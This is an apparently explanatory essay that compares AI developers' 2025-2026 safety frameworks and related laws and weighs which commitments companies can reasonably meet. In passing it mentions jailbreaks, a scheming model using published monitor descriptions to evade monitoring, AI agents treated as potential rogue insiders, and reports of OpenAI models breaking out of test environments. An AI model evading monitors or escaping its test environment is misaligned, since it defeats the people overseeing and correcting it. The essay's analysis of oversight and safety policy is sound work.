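Meta had a particular reason to decide in advance what it would do in each case, because it often published its models' weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers if it finds a problem, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models are safer because more people can inspect them. He was more cautious in July 2025, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", but he did not say which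 abilities would make Meta keep a model closed.

xAI began with a draft framework of about 2,000 words in February 2025 and replaced it in August. In its November review, the Future of Life Institute reported that the new version set numerical thresholds for a few critical risks. Such thresholds make a branch easier to check than words like "significant", provided the underlying test measures the danger well. The institute described the accompanying procedures as ones that "could be used" to manage risk, which suggests that xAI left itself more freedom over its response than over its measurements.

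### What outside reviewers found

The LessWrong comparison of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI frameworks found that all three share a basic structure, in which the companies test for roughly the same dangers and promise to reduce them to an acceptable level before release. The comparison noted that the companies did not call these documents plans, and it questioned whether they deserved the name. OpenAI, for example, listed resistance to "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, as a safeguard. That describes a result OpenAI wants but not how its engineers will achieve it.

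In July, the Future of Life Institute instead looked for a strategy that included the company's own estimate of its chance of success. In November, it looked for numerical limits on the risk that alignment or control would fail. It found no such quantitative plan from any company either time. In November, it also found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI for how they would "ensure" that people could control or align AGI, although it credited all three with regularly updating their research and planning.

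"Ensure" sets a high standard. Google had explained its strategy at length and admitted that it might not work, so the institute's complaint is better understood as being about whether the strategy was sufficient than about whether it was concrete. Google also had a scientific reason for not giving a number. Shah and colleagues wrote that testers can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, but that nobody yet knows how to convert this into an overall level of risk. Any limit published in 2025 would have been largely a guess. Hobbhahn thought rough guesses were still worth having, because critics can ask what they are based on.

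The reviewers also disagreed about what Google had promised. The institute counted Google's framework among those that commit a company to pausing if protections are inadequate. The LessWrong comparison pointed out that Google had said only that it might put development or release on hold. If so, Google could follow its framework without ever pausing.

### The scores

In the table, "met" means that a document gives outsiders enough detail to check the main point, and "partly" means that it gives only some of that detail. A safeguard that must be ready before a model reaches a certain ability counts as a partly met milestone. The marks for Meta and xAI are based on the institute's reviews, and a dash means that those reviews do not cover the point.

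| Document | Assumptions | Owners | Resources | Milestones | Branches | What had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | A separate road map for controlling Google's own AI agents |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | September 2025 version covers manipulation, more kinds of misalignment and large-scale internal use |
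| OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment* | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | New safeguards for models that work for long periods; safety cases |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Met | OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Version 3 dropped most automatic pauses and added a roadmap with dates |
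| Anthropic, *Putting up Bumpers* | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Anthropic set a dated alignment goal, then retired it |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | – | – | – | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August | – | – | – | Partly | Partly | Unclear |

A reasonable reader could give Google's paper full marks for assumptions, since no other document in the table explains and defends its assumptions so carefully. It gets "partly" because it does not state a lead time, a safety budget or the size of the risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's full marks for branches are also open to challenge, since OpenAI had not yet written its Critical standard and Anthropic had barely defined its highest safety levels. Someone who thinks a stop rule needs a clear condition for resuming would give both a lower mark.

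Anthropic's mark for owners is also generous, because the policy gave an office real authority but did not specify who would prevail if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. *Putting up Bumpers* gets "partly" for its new teams, but a strict reader could mark it "absent" because Bowman did not say who led them.

Developers could also argue that their documents should be read together. Google's framework supplies some of the branches and decision-makers that its research paper lacks, and OpenAI refers readers of its principles to the Preparedness Framework. Combining the documents helps each company, but Google's and OpenAI's still lack a budget and a date by which any particular safety technique should work. Anthropic does best on this reading because it gave a staffing figure and Amodei set a goal for 2027.

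The later changes were mixed. Anthropic added dates to its plan but removed much of its obligation to stop. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. It also turned the failures it had observed into new tests. These measures are more concrete than the 2025 principles, though OpenAI developed them in response to earlier problems.

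In its June 2026 road map, Google treats its own AI agents as potential rogue insiders and accepts that nobody may ever fully solve alignment, Fortune (2026) reported. That makes monitoring and restrictions more important than they were in the 2025 paper, which treated them as a backup. But the paper also warned that restrictions alone would not make a misaligned model a trustworthy researcher. If Google comes to depend mainly on restrictions, it will need another way to align later generations of AI.

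## Whether competing companies can reasonably meet the criteria

Most of the developers' documents from 2025 lacked a budget and dates for safety work. A developer could defend these omissions by arguing that its rivals may take fewer precautions, that a published plan may help thieves, that nobody can predict AI progress well, and that some of the work belongs to governments. Each objection has some force, though against different criteria. Rules in Europe and the United States now call for large developers to write down part of what the critics wanted, which helps show how much a single company can do.

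### Rivals that take fewer precautions

Anthropic relied on the first objection in February 2026, when it separated its own commitments from its recommendations to the industry. It had on its own introduced safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at a cost it described as reasonable, but it doubted that one company could do the same for more capable models. Anthropic was describing a collective-action problem, in which all the developers might prefer a slower race but each loses ground if it slows down alone.

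How far competition excuses a company for not meeting a criterion depends on how much meeting it would disadvantage the company against its rivals. Naming the person responsible for alignment creates no disadvantage. Reserving computing power for safety does, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Suppose the invented company with the six-month lead has as much research computing power as its nearest rival, and that progress is proportional to the computing power used to make models more capable. The company reserves 15% for safety and the rival reserves nothing. The company then makes as much progress in a year as the rival does in 10.2 months, so its lead shrinks by 1.8 months a year and lasts about three years and four months.

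The real lead might last longer, because extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns and most rivals do some safety research. It could also end sooner if the rival were first to automate its research. A long pause would set the company back much further. If it stopped for nine months, it would end up three months behind.

Williams and Freund of GovAI agree with Anthropic that the problem is real. They compare three things the company could have done with its old pledge to pause:

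- It could have kept the pledge and actually paused when its safeguards weren't ready, which would have meant falling behind.
- It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for careless competitors. That would have given it a reason to exaggerate how little risk its own models added.
- It could drop the pledge, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last option, which Anthropic chose, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't follow.

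They first reacted negatively to the change, and they still see drawbacks. If Anthropic had broken a pledge to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They don't expect the same reaction to a report admitting that the risk is unacceptably high and explaining why the company is going ahead anyway. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without disclosing more. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, so a weaker example could spread in the same way.

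By late 2026 OpenAI, at least, had not weakened its safety commitments after Anthropic weakened its own. It still had its rule for halting Critical models and had added safety reviews during training. But OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environments that year, which probably influenced the company more than anything Anthropic wrote.

The rewrite also changed the default safeguards. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors lacked them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic is unsure whether these conditions hold, as it often will be, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the strong ones.

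Being open about competition is therefore a poor substitute for an if-then commitment, but a company can turn it into one. The invented company could write, "If a rival is within two months of us, we will keep training, but a person will approve every change a model makes to its successor." This is less safe than a pause, but it tells employees and critics what the company will do in a close race, which Anthropic's promises to delay don't specify.

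### Plans that would help thieves and rivals

Hobbhahn had already allowed for secrecy by asking companies to publish their plans "minus secret information" and by giving decision-makers and outside experts priority over the public.

Anthropic handles its Frontier Safety Roadmap fairly similarly. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publishes a version without sensitive intellectual property or details that would reveal too much to attackers about its protections. This gives staff more access than Hobbhahn's minimum, although he did want ordinary employees to know if their leaders would accept much more risk than the employees would.

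Anthropic does not list outside experts among the people who receive the full roadmap. Hobbhahn valued such experts because they have different incentives and are less likely to share the company's blind spots. Anthropic has promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access to internal information, and these evaluators could serve as the outside experts if that information includes the full roadmap.

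Little of the information the five criteria require is inherently secret. A thief would gain almost nothing from learning that a company's head of alignment leads 60 researchers. A competitor might use her name to try to hire her, but it probably knows who she is already.

Dates for security work are more sensitive. If a company announces that it will finish an upgrade in July, a foreign intelligence agency has a reason to attack before then. Anthropic nevertheless publishes the 1 July 2027 deadline for its broadest security goal, so it must think the benefits outweigh that danger. Descriptions of monitors are riskier still, because AI models learn from text on the internet and a scheming model could use a published description to avoid the monitors. A company can publish the share of sabotage that its monitors must catch without explaining how they work.

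The need for secrecy is a good reason to remove details from a plan, but a company that wants people to believe what remains needs someone independent to read the full version.

### A playbook instead of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the development of version 3 of Anthropic's policy, questioned whether "plan" was the right word. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he wrote that a plan suggests a situation, such as starting a company, in which people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several specific things. But he thought the world had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew, though he considered that chance far too low.

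He therefore preferred a playbook, a set of actions that can each help even if people neglect the others. People would try several and do more of whatever worked. He described four kinds:

- **Alignment research.** One convincing demonstration of a deceptive model could strengthen the case for regulation. A cheap method that worked even on AI far beyond human ability could let aligned systems heavily outnumber misaligned ones.
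- **Standards and monitoring.** Even a loose, voluntary standard would give companies a reason to move more carefully. At best, governments would turn it into law and enforce it internationally.
- **A successful, careful AI company.** It could pay for safety research and develop practices for others to copy. With a lead of several months, it could use its models to do huge amounts of safety research.
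- **Information security.** A few excellent security staff could make it much harder for a state to steal a powerful model.

Karnofsky disclosed a conflict of interest relevant to the third item. His wife is co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He called helping an AI company the trickiest of the four items, because it can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders have no foolproof way to judge its leaders.

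A playbook can succeed even if some of its measures fail, whereas the plan Dickens criticised needed all eight of its conditions to hold. Suppose that alignment research, standards and a careful company each had a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe without the others. If those chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If all three always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be only 20%. The chances are probably connected to some degree. For instance, a regulator can't usefully require companies to align their models if researchers haven't found out how.

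Most of the criteria for a plan also apply to a playbook. Someone has to state the assumption that each action helps whether or not the others are taken, so that people can dispute it. Each action also needs an owner and a budget. Karnofsky was writing for individuals, and he thought most of them could reasonably choose the work that suited them best. If everyone at an AI company did that, there might be nobody protecting the models. "Do more of what's working" is the beginning of a branch, but to complete it, a company has to decide how it will tell what is working and when it will check.

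Asking companies to schedule research results years ahead is less reasonable, because a company can't sensibly promise that a particular alignment method will work by 2029. It can instead set a date for the next test of that method and decide in advance what result would justify more funding.

Uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive is no reason to leave out a forecast either. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* complained that people plan too much around one median year for AGI, and argued that a range of dates would lead to more robust decisions. Greater uncertainty makes it more important for a plan to have branches. A company that gives a range can decide which work must be ready for the earliest date and which can wait.

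### The part that governments would play

Hobbhahn had assumed that governments would do little before AI could replace top researchers. A commenter on *What’s the short timeline plan?* found this plausible, but pointed out that it excluded work to make the American government more likely to get involved, or to act well if it did. The commenter sketched an alternative that would include:

- demonstrations of AI's dangerous abilities
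- briefings for senior policymakers, by people who had practised answering objections
- plans for what the other companies should do if one developer pulled far ahead, such as joining forces with it or making a costly joint effort to get governments to act
- preparations to help governments detect and respond to emergencies
- detailed proposals, ready for the moment governments become more worried, such as an international AI project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN

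The commenter thought people should be very unsure how the American government would react. ChatGPT had increased the government's interest in AI far more than many people expected, and Congress had passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 2001.

Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone set out in more detail a plan that relied mainly on governance, and he did not defend leaving governments out. Writing his own post had helped him to prioritise, and he thought a similar post about governance might do the same for that field.

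A company cannot decide what a government will do, but it can include in its plan what it will ask for, when it will ask, and how it will act if the government refuses. Anthropic's policy goals for December 2026 and January 2027 set dates for such requests, though the company can meet the January goal by explaining why it has no proposal, and it has not said what it will do if governments ignore it. The commenter's question about companies that fall behind is more awkward to answer, because discussing a competitor's unbeatable lead could make it harder for a company to raise money. None of Anthropic's three conditional commitments covers that case.

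Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the collective-action problem, it should campaign for regulation more actively than it had by March 2026. They acknowledge that the political climate made this difficult. The outline of possible legislation that Anthropic's chief executive published in November partly addresses their criticism.

### What existing rules require

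Karnofsky hoped a few companies would adopt voluntary standards and governments would then copy them, because officials generally prefer to copy what already works. Something like this has happened. Williams and Freund describe the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for rules in the European Union, California and New York.

The European rules are the most detailed. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, and these companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The code's safety chapter covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from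 artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that between 5 and 15 companies worldwide had such models in mid-2025.

California's law, SB 53, binds developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* explains that some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

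| | EU code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Responsibilities for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risk, at every level of the company | A description of internal governance | Similar to California |
| Resources | "Appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power | No amount | No amount |
| Timelines | A forecast of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk | No forecast | No forecast |
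| Triggers | Measurable levels of risk, and a rule to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Thresholds and safeguards that the company chooses | Similar to California |

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows for uncertainty by letting companies give their forecasts as ranges or probability distributions, and it requires them to explain their assumptions. The European AI Office, which oversees these rules, agrees to treat companies' statements about future developments as subject to change. A developer that signs the code can therefore hardly claim that the future is too uncertain to write a forecast.

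The code's requirements for owners are also fairly strict. Under its standard arrangement, the executives who run research and products manage the risks those activities create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their risk management and "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, was also its chief science officer when he took that role. He could be one of the executives who manage risk, but the company would need someone else to monitor that work.

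Signatories usually have to define measurable levels for each type of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. They must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would make that judgement wrong, and update their report if one occurs. Together these requirements come close to a complete branch, except that the company decides what counts as acceptable and only has to justify its choice.

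Anthropic has signed the code, so it may face a firmer rule in Europe than in its own policy, which no longer includes its pledge to pause. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have also signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. A shared rule reduces the collective-action problem, because each company knows that several rivals have made the same promise. It doesn't eliminate the problem, because neither Meta nor any leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories.

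Signatories must also describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and which safeguards they intend to add for future versions. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a short safety plan, though signatories don't have to give a date for each safeguard.

The code handles secrecy much as Hobbhahn suggested. Companies give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A regulator differs somewhat from the independent critic Hobbhahn had in mind, but it has powers that critics lack. The Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

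### Why a fine for broken promises can reward vague ones

California relies more on the companies' own promises. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer must also update the framework every year and report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026).

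This makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A developer that promises its safety team 60 researchers and provides 50 has broken its framework, while one that promises "sufficient" staff can argue that 50 was sufficient. The $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies a developer as "large", so a public lawsuit would probably worry a company more.

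Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents to meet their legal duties. They may have done so for convenience, because laws require particular information in a particular form. Separate documents might also let a company keep its more ambitious goals out of the one the state can enforce. If so, Anthropic may have been willing to date the goals in its roadmap partly because nobody can sue over them. Lawmakers could make vagueness less advantageous by requiring every large developer to state a figure of its own choosing.

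None of the three sets of rules requires a company to say how many months of delay it would accept, how far ahead of its rivals it is, what share of its computing power goes to safety, or when any safety technique should be ready.

The rules also don't prove that companies can carry out everything they write down. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the European code. An earlier version, which METR (2025) released for anyone to copy, had headings for estimated timelines, responsibilities and resource allocation, and a developer could adapt it at little expense. The laws are good evidence that companies can describe owners, forecasts and triggers, but much weaker evidence that they can afford to act on them.

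### What each criterion would cost

| Criterion | Cheap | Costly | Impossible alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Writing down a forecast, the main dangers and an estimated lead | Admitting in public that the risk is high | Knowing exactly how far behind rivals are |
| Owners | Naming an office and a successor | Letting the owner stop profitable work | Nothing |
| Resources | Stating how many staff and how much computing power safety work now gets | Guaranteeing a share for several years | Protecting models against the top-priority attacks of leading states |
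| Milestones | Setting dates for tests, reports and upgrades | Keeping to them when products need the same engineers | Getting governments to act by a set date |
| Branches | Writing rules for stopping one training run or withdrawing one model | Pausing for months | Keeping the world safe by pausing while careless rivals continue |

Competition does not justify omitting anything in the "cheap" column. Owners are the clearest case, because even the more demanding part of that criterion takes power from other executives more than it hurts the company's position in the race. Williams and Freund also suggest requiring the board's approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of ability, which would be another small burden.

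The more burdensome criteria are harder to demand, but developers' behaviour shows roughly how much disruption they can handle. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and later postponed a training run by six weeks. Both companies remained among the leaders. A developer that can accept such a delay when it chooses to can probably promise one in advance.

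The company would still take a bigger risk by promising a delay, because the delay might come just as a rival caught up. It could limit that risk by capping the delay, as the invented company did when it agreed to postpone its next run by at most three months. It could not use the same argument to justify promising a year-long pause, which no leading developer has come close to trying.

A company can't achieve the items in the last column on its own, but it can plan for not having them. For example, to protect against the most determined states, the invented company could name the national security agency whose help it needs, ask for that help by a stated date, and add another rule: "If we have no agreement by June 2027, we will keep our most capable models on an isolated network and accept that our research will be slower."
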